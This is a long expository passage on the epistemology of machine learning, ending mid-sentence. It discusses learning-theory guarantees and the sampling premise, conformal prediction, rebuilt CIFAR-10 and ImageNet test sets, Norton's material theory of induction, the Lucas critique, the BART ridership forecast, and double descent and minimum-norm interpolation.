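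The sequence of classes can also be infinite, with no limit on their VC dimension. Harman and Kulkarni explain that, with a suitable sequence, the expected error then approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve. But nobody can calculate in advance a number of examples that will be enough for every distribution.

### Good rules and useful guarantees

All these margins limit the generalisation gap, and they hold equally for a class in which every rule is bad. Learning theorists call the lowest expected error in a class its *approximation error*, and the amount by which the chosen rule's expected error exceeds it the *estimation error*. More examples reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error. If good mangoes lie in a ring around the middle of the square, no straight line will separate them well from the bad ones, and the training error on a large sample will be high.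 *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* counts this as a merit of uniform convergence, because the user will probably notice that the class was a poor choice.

Sometimes no choice of hypothesis class can eliminate error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine predicting a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best possible rule misclassifies 40% of people of that height.

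For large model classes, the guarantee may be true but useless. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^32,000,000 rules. By the union bound, guaranteeing a margin of ten points would take about 1.1 billion examples. Glenn Shafer, a statistician who took part in the *Abstracta* symposium, remarked that the theory needs such enormous samples that it can't explain why its own best-known product, the support vector machine, works well. The problem is worse for large neural networks, because they can fit even randomly assigned labels. The bound for a fixed rule on fresh test cases still holds for any network, but it only helps measure how well the network performs and doesn't explain why it performs well.

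Another participant, the philosopher Michael Strevens, objected that learning theory justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce. A traveller boarding a plane wants a reason to believe today's aerodynamics, but learning theory offers only the assurance that the method behind it will eventually lead to the truth. Harman and Kulkarni replied that the examples and the features of a new case together provide evidence for classifying it in a particular way. They also said they were not offering a general theory of scientific inquiry. Strevens's complaint seems too strong where the VC dimension is finite, since the bounds then apply to the sample in hand as well as to the long run. He is right, though, that the best predictive rule need not be a true description of anything, since "male" is the best guess for someone 1.70 metres tall but is often false.

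### The premise about sampling

The proofs use both parts of the i.i.d. premise. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality could multiply the separate means because the draws are independent. If a test set of 10,000 pictures consists of 1,000 different ones copied ten times each, the margin is 4.3 points, the same as for a test set of 1,000. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider independence a safe assumption for handwritten digits collected from many people. They say drug discovery violates it heavily, because testing is expensive and researchers therefore label only a few carefully selected compounds.

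The premise also requires the distribution to stay the same. If 5% of the cases in use come from a new source and the rule gets them all wrong, its error can rise by almost five percentage points, however many examples came from the old source. Shafer traces this worry to 1703, when Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz about using records of past deaths to estimate how often a young person outlives an old one. Leibniz answered that new diseases attack mankind, so past deaths, however many are observed, do not limit what may happen later.

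Shafer doubts that many applications satisfy the i.i.d. premise. The data sets used to compare learning methods generally fail tests for it, and researchers routinely shuffle them first. Shuffling makes the training and test portions comparable with each other, but neither portion includes next year's cases. Harman and Kulkarni answer that some useful applications, such as reading handwritten postcodes, come close enough, that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly, and that much of it extends to certain kinds of dependent data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* calls the premise a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The premise is thus a version of Hume's principle precise enough to test on past data, but it can't be proved for future data.

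### Conformal prediction

Some guarantees need slightly less than i.i.d. cases. They require only that the cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains. Shafer worked with Vladimir Vovk and Alexander Gammerman on *conformal prediction*, which uses exchangeability to attach a confidence level to the predictions of any method, whatever its VC dimension.

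We can turn a finished rule's predictions of delivery times into intervals by measuring the size of its error on 99 deliveries that played no part in fitting it. If the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, we state each new prediction as an interval of 12 minutes either side. If the 99 deliveries and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has a 90% probability of containing the true delivery time. For classification, the same procedure gives a set of labels instead of an interval.

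A poor rule produces wide intervals, but they still contain the true value 90% of the time. Like expected error, this rate is an average, so the intervals for a few remote addresses could miss every time. If the firm changes its drivers, the new deliveries are no longer exchangeable with the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rebuilt test sets

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested how well the assumption of an unchanged source holds in favourable conditions. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The accuracy of a broad range of deep learning models was 4 to 10 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test set.

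Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the experiment to ImageNet. They drew candidate pictures from each dataset's original source and followed the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, the source was a larger image collection, and two graduate students did the labelling. For ImageNet, they used pictures from a similar period on the photo site Flickr, and paid online workers did the labelling. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

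| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (110 layers) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet (152 layers) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

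Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first was chance, which could not account for drops this large, since with 10,000 pictures a 95% interval extends at most one point either way. (Their interval is narrower than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact probabilities for counts of right and wrong answers.) The second was that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test pictures, so the models no longer counted as fixed rules. If so, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures. But each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

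That left a difference between the old and new distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate pictures, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. The models date from 2018 or earlier, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems. But the researchers had tried hard to reproduce the original distribution and still missed it by enough to make the usual margin of error misleading.

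### Targets nobody can sample

Sometimes nobody can rebuild a test set. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that good accuracy on held-out examples justifies using a model elsewhere only if the new setting resembles the test data. Astronomers reconstruct images of distant objects from sparse, noisy radio signals, using patterns learned from synthetic or everyday pictures. Geoscientists infer ancient climates from ice cores, tree rings and lake sediments. Nobody can draw a random sample of either target with the correct answers attached. Adversaries pose a different problem because they can choose cases to defeat the model after its developers have tested it.

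Spelda and Stritecky add that the i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions are themselves inductive, so using them to prove that a model will be reliable is circular. They think one can justify at most a model's optimality, and they use Schurz's meta-induction to do so. One version of meta-induction combines m methods, and after n rounds its success rate is at most 1.78√(ln m / n) below that of the best method, whatever the sequence of events. For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 2.7 percentage points. But meta-induction depends on learning how earlier predictions turned out, and nobody can check a reconstructed climate against the real one. They conclude that such reconstructions are at best optimal relative to what we can observe now.

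The theorems of statistical learning theory remain valid despite this objection because they are conditional on the sampling premise. *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?* (2024) keeps the assumption of a fixed distribution. It argues that a penalty on complexity narrows down the many rules that fit a sample, and that this penalty meets the requirements of Norton's account of induction.

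### Convergence as a standard

The philosopher Hanti Lin defends learning theory's standards differently. In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2022) complained that statistics and neighbouring fields had said almost nothing to justify the most familiar induction, from many black ravens to "all ravens are black". In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin (2024) derives the standards of several fields from the single principle that one should aim for the highest standard of convergence the problem allows.

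A method can be certain to reach the exact truth eventually about the ravens, as about the green emeralds, provided that any non-black raven would be observed at some point. No method can be certain of eventually determining whether a coin is fair, because a fair coin and a biased one can produce the same endless sequence of tosses. The best available standard is a high probability of the exact answer. No method can meet even that standard for every possible bias when estimating the coin's bias, because there are more values between 0 and 1 than finite sequences of tosses, so every method has some values that it never outputs. A method can still have a high probability of getting close.

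On Lin's account, supervised learning can at least meet this last standard, which here means a high probability that the learned predictor's expected error is close to the lowest in the class. The principle therefore requires it as a minimum. This explains why statisticians accept a weaker standard than logicians who study the raven problem, and why neither choice is arbitrary.

The minimum standard allows poor performance on finite samples. A method that ignores its first billion examples and then behaves sensibly would meet it, because the number of examples needed can be any finite number and can differ between distributions. Lin notes a higher standard, which requires one sample size to be enough for every distribution. Finite VC dimension makes that standard achievable, so by Lin's own principle a user with such a class should insist on it. Both standards assume i.i.d. sampling, and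 neither addresses Leibniz's point about new diseases.

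## The structural theory position: known mechanisms license extrapolation

Statistical guarantees no longer hold when the source of the cases changes, which is why Leibniz worried about new diseases. Advocates of structural theory think that knowing how the outputs come about justifies predictions outside the data, and that a close fit to the observed cases can't replace this knowledge. Someone who knows that spoiled milk made the oatmeal taste bad, and that today's milk is fresh, has some reason to expect a good hot, bright bowl even if the kitchen has never served one.

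### Norton's material theory of induction

Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) that facts about a particular subject determine which inductive inferences are good in that subject. Many accounts of induction look for a universal rule, such as "some A are B, so all A are B", but he argues that there is no such rule.

Norton's main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. A ton of uranium ore yielded about eight kilograms of barium chloride containing a trace of radium chloride, and Curie carried out several thousand crystallisations to separate a few specks. In 1903 she reported that radium chloride crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride. Ernest Rutherford repeated this in 1913 as a fact about radium salts in general.

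The rule "some A are B, so all A are B" cannot explain their confidence, because it would equally support the conclusion that all radium chloride is in Paris. Norton attributes that confidence to what crystallographers had established over the previous century, that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. The inference is still risky because a few substances have several forms, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. Curie reduced this risk by describing the crystals as matching those of the barium salt. The two elements are chemically so similar that a second form of the radium salt would probably have a counterpart in the barium salt.

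An inference of this kind can fail by reaching a false conclusion or by being unjustified. Suppose a town has had snow every winter on record. If its climate is stable, predicting snow next winter is reasonable, though it may turn out wrong. If the climate is warming fast, the same prediction from the same record is unjustified, even if snow happens to fall. The record alone may not show whether the climate is stable or warming.

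In this scheme, random sampling warrants reasoning with probabilities if it is a fact about the domain, for example when a lottery machine selects the cases. Norton objects only to assuming probabilities by default. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to give up general rules as well, since these can take local assumptions, such as a model class, as inputs.

### How an invariance can fix a law

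Norton asks how the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. It could be the odd numbers, the odd primes with 1 added, or the decimal digits of 359/2,645. Nothing in the four numbers favours one of these. But Galileo met the same sequence as the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, and he also held that these ratios are the same whatever unit of time one uses. Doubling the unit means adding the distances in pairs:

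| Continuation | Distances | With the unit doubled | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 4, 12, 20 | 1 : 3 : 5 |
| Odd primes and 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 4, 12, 24 | 1 : 3 : 6 |
| Digits of 359/2,645 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 7 | 4, 12, 9 | 1 : 3 : 2.25 |

Among sequences that begin 1, 3, only the odd numbers keep their ratios when the unit of time changes. Let s(t) be the total distance a body has fallen after time t, measured so that s(1) = 1. If the ratios do not depend on the unit, then s(nk) = s(n) × s(k) for every whole number n and every unit k. The only increasing functions with this property are the powers s(t) = tᵖ. The body falls three times as far in the second interval as in the first, so s(2) = 1 + 3 = 4 and p = 2. The first two distances and the invariance of the ratios therefore determine the distance fallen at every later time.

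The invariance is a claim about falling bodies that goes beyond the measurements, and it fails when air resistance is significant. A skydiver approaches a steady speed and from then on covers nearly equal distances in equal times. Air resistance gives the fall a time scale, so the ratios depend on the unit of time. A usable theory therefore needs a stated range of validity, which here covers falls that are short enough, or bodies that are heavy enough, for air resistance to be negligible.

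Conserved quantities also constrain cases that nobody has tried. If energy is conserved and friction is negligible, an object that starts from rest and slides down five vertical metres reaches 9.9 metres per second, whatever the shape of the slide. Tests on straight slides therefore support a prediction for a curved one.

### Smoothness and global restrictions

Economists often have to predict outside their data, because governments ask about taxes and prices that nobody has tried. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) follows the economist Charles Manski in explaining why ordinary smoothness assumptions, such as continuity, are not enough for this. These assumptions mean that nearby inputs have nearby outputs, but they do not settle whether a price outside the observed range is near enough to the closest observed one to have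 a similar output. Extrapolation needs a *global restriction*, an assumption about how inputs relate to outputs everywhere, including outside the data.

Suppose a shop sells 120 lamps a month at £8 and 100 at £10, with no random variation, and wants to know how many it would sell at £12.

| Assumption about sales | Possible sales at £12 |
|---|---|
| They vary continuously with price | Any number |
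| They change by at most 15 for each £1 | 70 to 130 |
| They never rise when the price rises | 0 to 100 |
| They never rise, and the fall never gets steeper | 80 to 100 |
| They follow a straight line | 80 |

The second row shows that smoothness can support extrapolation if it comes with a numerical limit that holds everywhere. Such a limit is also a global restriction and needs defending like any other. Stronger assumptions give narrower predictions but are more likely to be false. Aboutaleb and colleagues illustrate the econometric approach with a straight demand line whose downward slope agrees with economic theory. But the theory they cite supports only the direction of the slope, so it justifies only the range in the third row.

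### Interventions and the Lucas critique

Predictions can also fail inside the observed range. Aboutaleb and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Susan Athey, in which hotels raise their prices in the high season, so high prices coincide with high occupancy. Suppose 50% of rooms are occupied at £100 and 90% at £200. A line through these points gives 58% at £120, which may be a fair guess for a travel agency that sees only the advertised price. If a new tax raises the low-season price from £100 to £120, the line still predicts that occupancy will rise to 58%, but the tax would not attract guests.

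The season affects both price and demand, but other causal structures could have produced the same data. A structural theory adds a claim about which relations stay the same when someone intervenes. For the hotels, that claim might be that the number of people willing to pay a given price in a given season does not depend on why the hotel charges that price.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the large models used to advise governments had a similar fault. Their equations summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies, but people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. A simplified example, with all figures in per cent, is

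unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect inflation of 2%, the data follow the line "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation". The line predicts that raising inflation to 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, and a government that relied on the line is left with higher inflation. More data from the earlier period would make the fitted line more precise but would not show that it depends on expectations.

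This argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. Lucas proposed modelling people's preferences and the available technology, which he expected to stay the same under a new policy, and deriving behaviour from them. The critique does not show that any particular set of preferences is stable, so this remains an assumption that could fail in the same way as the fitted line.

### The BART forecast

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. Planners usually used gravity models, which predict the flow of travellers between two zones from the sizes of the zones and the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that these models could predict little about an entirely new form of transport.

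McFadden modelled individual choices instead. Each way of getting to work has a *utility*, a score for how attractive it is to a particular person. The part V that researchers can measure depends on things like cost, travel time and walking time. With m options, the probability that the person chooses option i is

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + … + e^(Vₘ))

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) describes a model of this kind, with weights estimated from 771 commuters who drove alone, shared cars or took buses before BART opened. To include BART, the researchers calculated its costs and times, applied the same weights, and added its terms to the sum. This assumes that a minute or a dollar matters as much to someone on a train as to someone on a bus.

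By McFadden's account, BART was forecast to carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART's management expected 258,500 total riders in 1975, but 131,400 came.

The success is less impressive in Train's full results, which compare the model's predictions with the choices of commuters surveyed after BART opened.

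| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% |

The predicted total for BART is 12.3%, nearer to the official 15% than to the actual 6.8%. When Train removed the option of walking to BART, along with the four people who had chosen it, the predicted share became 6.3% and the actual share 6.2%. The other shares in McFadden's comparison also match this recalculation, so his famous figures apparently leave out the option the model predicted least accurately. The survey was also too small to confirm such close agreement. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, which implies about 635 commuters and a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way.

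McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. Train looked for the causes. The formula implies that a new option leaves the ratio between any two existing ones unchanged, which can exaggerate the use of public transport if commuters regard trains and buses as near-substitutes. This could explain only part of the error, since the original model overpredicted public transport by 37% and two models without that property still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. Walking to BART evidently had some drawback that the model's variables missed and that data from before the opening could not have revealed. The team had also taken walking times to bus stops from a simulation of the network planned for 1980, which had more bus lines than existed in 1975.

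The model still came within about 1.3 points for people who reached BART by bus or car, even though no one in its data had chosen a train. This is good evidence that some of the structure carried over, but weak evidence that theory beats curve fitting, because the official forecast was hardly a careful fit. McFadden describes it as loosely based on gravity models, with some boosterism added.

### The theory-free ideal

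McFadden's team stated its assumptions, so Train could find out which had failed. Some writers think machine learning doesn't need such assumptions. In 2008 the journalist Chris Anderson argued that large data sets had made theory unnecessary. The philosophers Srećković, Berber and Filipović have since argued, more cautiously, that machine learning models make no prior assumptions about the mechanism behind a phenomenon. They regard this as a weakness when scientists want explanations.

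Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls the wish to remove theory from research the *theory-free ideal* and argues that nobody can achieve it. Machine learning is a form of induction, and induction always requires background assumptions. Researchers decide what to measure, how to represent it, which architecture to use and what counts as success, and each decision draws on some conception of the subject.

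One of Andrews's two case studies is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its inputs include related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that change together in evolution may touch in the folded protein. During training, its designers also penalised shapes that violated the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids.

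The other case is a popular way of displaying gene activity in single cells. Researchers reduce the measurements from a very large number of dimensions to a few tens, then to two, and look for groups of cells in the resulting picture. They value the method because they consider it data-driven and free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The picture obscured the shape's structure and showed groups that were not there.

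Andrews is right that neither project was free of assumptions, but uses "theory" to mean any domain knowledge or conception of the subject. Deciding to label photographs as "cat" or "dog" involves theory in this sense, yet it gives no reason to expect good predictions under new conditions. Srećković and colleagues mean assumptions about mechanisms, which many trained models do lack. AlphaFold 2 falls somewhere in between, since its designers supplied the bond geometry and left it to learn most of the folding from examples. Two case studies also cannot show that explicit theory made the difference between success and failure.

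### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun was shifting about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. He again proposed unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, a different theory of gravity.

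Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, but the Uranus calculation had omitted a cause, while for Mercury the law itself was slightly wrong. An unexplained discrepancy in an orbit does not show which kind of error produced it, so a theory's earlier success is limited evidence for the next case. Astronomers could at least use the theory to work out where to look, which gave them a chance of discovering the mistake. The prediction of Neptune was also partly lucky, since Le Verrier put the planet's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, and the true figure is 30.

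A correct mechanism can also give bad predictions if a parameter estimate is wrong. Suppose a quantity grows continuously at 2% a year and researchers estimate 2.2%. Their prediction is about 2% too high after ten years and 22% too high after a century. The difference could easily go unnoticed in data from the first decade.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, distinguishes errors in the data, the model, any approximations used to calculate predictions, and the estimated parameters. Reducing one kind can increase another, since a more detailed model usually has more parameters to estimate. Statistical methods can deal with random errors whose distribution is known. Estimating how far the model may be wrong requires further assumptions, which nobody can test under every future condition.

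Scorzato notes that Newton's laws passed extensive tests for over two centuries before physicists discovered that they do not always hold. Relativity now gives the range in which they are accurate, which Newton's theory did not. A physicist in 1800 could have used Newton's formula for kinetic energy with equal confidence at a tenth of the speed of light and at nine tenths. The result is less than 1% too low at the lower speed, but less than a third of the correct value at the higher one.

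### The regress objection

Theories themselves come from finite data. Curie relied on a fact about crystals, but crystallographers had inferred that fact from samples, presumably with the help of other facts. As *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) explains, Norton accepts that the facts supporting an induction are often results of earlier inductions. Critics object that this leads either to an endless regress or to a first inference that no fact supports. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that Norton escapes this problem.

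In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2024) concedes that his critics John Worrall and Tom Kelly were right about the first version of the theory. He now replies that scientific claims support one another, like the stones of an arch, rather than each level resting only on the one below. For example, archaeologists use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and they use radiocarbon dating to check dates from historical records.

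Norton argues that such circles can be harmless, and nineteenth-century chemistry shows how scientists can escape them. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, 16 times as much. Chemists therefore needed the formula to find the weight, but they also needed the weight to find the formula. They took more than half a century to settle the matter, using evidence such as the densities of gases and the heat needed to warm different elements. Scientists can rely on a hypothesis provisionally in this way, but they must later find independent evidence for it.

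A good answer to the charge that theory adds nothing to a fitted curve is that a theory lets evidence from other cases bear on the new one. For example, someone predicting the orbit of a newly discovered comet can draw on observations of planets, moons and earlier comets. A theory that connects evidence in this way can also fail, because two lines of evidence might disagree at each new connection.

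The structural theory position is a weaker answer to Hume. The counting theorem applies to the full set of observations as well as to three points on a graph, so the whole network of theories could still fail tomorrow. Norton replies that Hume's problem arises from trying to justify universal rules of induction, and that his theory has none. But a sceptic can ask why we should trust the network, and that question doesn't depend on rules.

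Norton also separates whether an inference has a warrant from whether anyone can know that it does. An inference has a warrant if the background fact behind it is true. By this standard, Le Verrier's inference to Vulcan never had one, because Newton's theory did not hold exactly for Mercury, although nobody in 1859 could have known that. For a person deciding whether to rely on a prediction, it matters more whether they can know the inference has a warrant, and that depends on how thoroughly scientists have tested the theory in conditions like those the prediction covers.

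Many applications have no theory to test. Nobody can write down a mechanism, with known parameters and a stated range of validity, that leads from the brightness of a million pixels to the word "dog". Trained networks still label new photographs well, so their success on such tasks must have another explanation.

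## The interpolation position: fit everything and choose the smoothest rule

Many neural networks that label new photographs well also fit their training examples exactly. Statisticians had long taken an exact fit as a sign that a rule has learned noise. Two sets of experiments in the late 2010s persuaded many researchers that exact fitting is not a problem if the method picks a smooth rule from those that fit.

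### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then replaced every label with one chosen at random from the ten categories and retrained the networks with the same settings. The table gives the accuracies of networks trained without explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third network connects every pixel to each of 512 units.

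| Network | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One layer of 512 units | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gets 10% right, so they had memorised nearly every training example and learned nothing useful. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 categories.

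A capacity bound of the kind Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved is the same for true and random labels, because it must hold even for a distribution that assigns labels at random. The Inception network's generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so any valid bound for its class has to allow a gap of about 90 points. Considering only the rules that training can reach does not avoid the problem, because the same training procedure reached rules that memorise random labels, so that part of the class must be large too.

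Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the good results either. Adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and randomly cropped copies of the images raised the Inception network's accuracy on new images from 85.8% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, regularisation raised accuracy more, from 59.8% to 77.8%, but even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the pattern in the intact labels while memorising the random ones.

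### Double descent

In the textbook account, error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as the model class grows. It falls at first because the larger class contains better rules, then rises because the method starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) followed the curve beyond the point where the model fits the training data exactly.

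Their main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each feature was a wave with a random direction and frequency across the space of possible images, and the method chose only how much of each wave to add. The error on new digits traced the usual U as the number of features grew towards 10,000. At 10,000, with one feature per example, the fit became exact and the rule was useless for classifying new digits. Beyond that the error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U. They named this pattern *double descent*.

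The same shape appeared in networks with one hidden layer and in decision trees, and also in speech and text data. The networks had to match ten outputs for each of 4,000 digits, so the fit became exact at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

The discovery of double descent was partly a rediscovery, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points to related work going back to 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the peak had escaped wider notice because it is narrow and because regularisation and stopping training early both flatten it. They also note that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks of the time had, so the old U-shaped curve was a better guide to those networks than their own account.

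### Counting parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis of some of these curves switches from one quantity to another partway along. In the experiment with trees, the axis first shows the number of leaves in a single tree, then, once that tree is as large as it can get, the number of trees averaged. Plotted separately, each quantity gives an ordinary curve. Adding leaves eventually stops helping or does harm, while adding trees keeps helping or at least does no harm. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier or later.

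A similar change, which is easy to miss, occurs in the experiment with random waves. Up to 10,000 features, each new feature gives the method one more quantity to fit. Beyond that, the method still fits only 10,000 quantities, and more features only improve the set of patterns it builds them from.

Curth and colleagues propose a different measure of capacity for methods that predict a weighted sum of the training labels. They sum the squared weights behind each prediction, average these sums over new inputs, and multiply by the number of training examples. A method that averages the labels of the 100 nearest of 10,000 examples gives each a weight of 1/100, so it has 10,000 × 100 × (1/100)² = 100 effective parameters. A method that copies the nearest label has 10,000. When they plotted the errors of trees, boosting (which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the last) and linear regression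 against this measure, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

This explains much of what was puzzling about those three cases, but it doesn't restore the old guarantees. The measure depends on how a fitted method behaves on new inputs, whereas the capacity of a model class is fixed before anyone sees the data. Curth and colleagues also leave deep networks, where the puzzle started, for later work.

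Classical statisticians often measured how well a rule predicts fresh labels at the *same* inputs, which helps to explain why they never observed a second descent. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², every exact fit has an expected squared error of 2σ² on that test, with σ² from the noise in the original labels and σ² from the noise in the fresh ones, so choosing a smoother exact fit cannot lower the error. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) contrasts this test with prediction at new inputs.

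### The smallest exact fit

Belkin's *Fit without fear* turns these findings into a principle. Among the functions that fit the data perfectly, a method should select the smoothest, "according to some notion of functional smoothness". On this view, a larger model class helps because it may contain a smoother exact fit. For example, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points exactly with 40 random features and again with 4,000. The curve was visibly smoother with 4,000 features, and the size of the weights, on a common scale, fell from about 695 to 159.

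Linear regression can follow this principle without being explicitly programmed to. It predicts w · x, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The *norm* ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the size of the weights. Predictions for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most ‖w‖ × r, so a rule with a small norm is smooth.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. The weights (1, 2) fit it, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and so do (5, 0). At the new input (2, −1), the first pair predicts 0 and the second predicts 10. Every exact fit has the form

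w = (1, 2) + t × (2, −1)

for some number t, because (2, −1) is at right angles to the training input and adding it leaves the prediction there unchanged. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² = 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. The smallest exact fit is (1, 2), with norm 2.24, while (5, 0) has norm 5.

The general case works the same way. Put the n training inputs in the rows of a matrix X with more columns than rows, and assume that no row is a combination of the others. Any weights split into a combination of the training inputs, Xᵀa, and a part v at right angles to all of them. The part v has no effect on the training predictions, so an exact fit requires XXᵀa = y. This has exactly one solution for a. Since ‖w‖² = ‖Xᵀa‖² + ‖v‖², the smallest exact fit has v = 0:

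w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

*Gradient descent*, the basic method for training networks, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. For a linear rule with squared error, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they never gain a component at right angles to those inputs, so any exact fit they reach is the smallest one. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5), (0.875, 1.75) and on towards (1, 2). If they started at (4, −2) instead, they would approach (5, 0).

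The same arithmetic accounts for the peak in double descent. Take two examples with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and slightly noisy labels 1 and 1.1. With two features, the only exact fit has weights (−9, 10) and predicts 6 at (1, 1.5). If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the exact fit with the smallest weights overall is about (0.50, 0.50, 0.10), and it predicts 1.25 at (1, 1.5, 0). When there are just enough features for an exact fit, the method may need huge weights to reproduce a little noise, whereas extra features let it do so with smaller weights.

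Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with the smallest-norm solution of a *kernel* method, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of derived features. The solution misread only 1.2% of new digits, and regularisation did not improve it. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A smaller norm therefore does not indicate a better rule when the features differ.

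For deep networks the derivation no longer applies, since training changes the features as well as their weights. Belkin and colleagues cite some evidence that training still tends towards small norms. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that gradient descent explains why networks generalise. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and the results on new cases were competitive. This may be because smooth rules take up more of the space of possible weights.

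### When fitting noise is harmless

A rule that reproduces every noisy label seems bound to pass the noise on to new cases. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, describes a simple method that avoids this. It averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, giving each the weight

ln(distance to neighbour k + 1 / distance to this neighbour)

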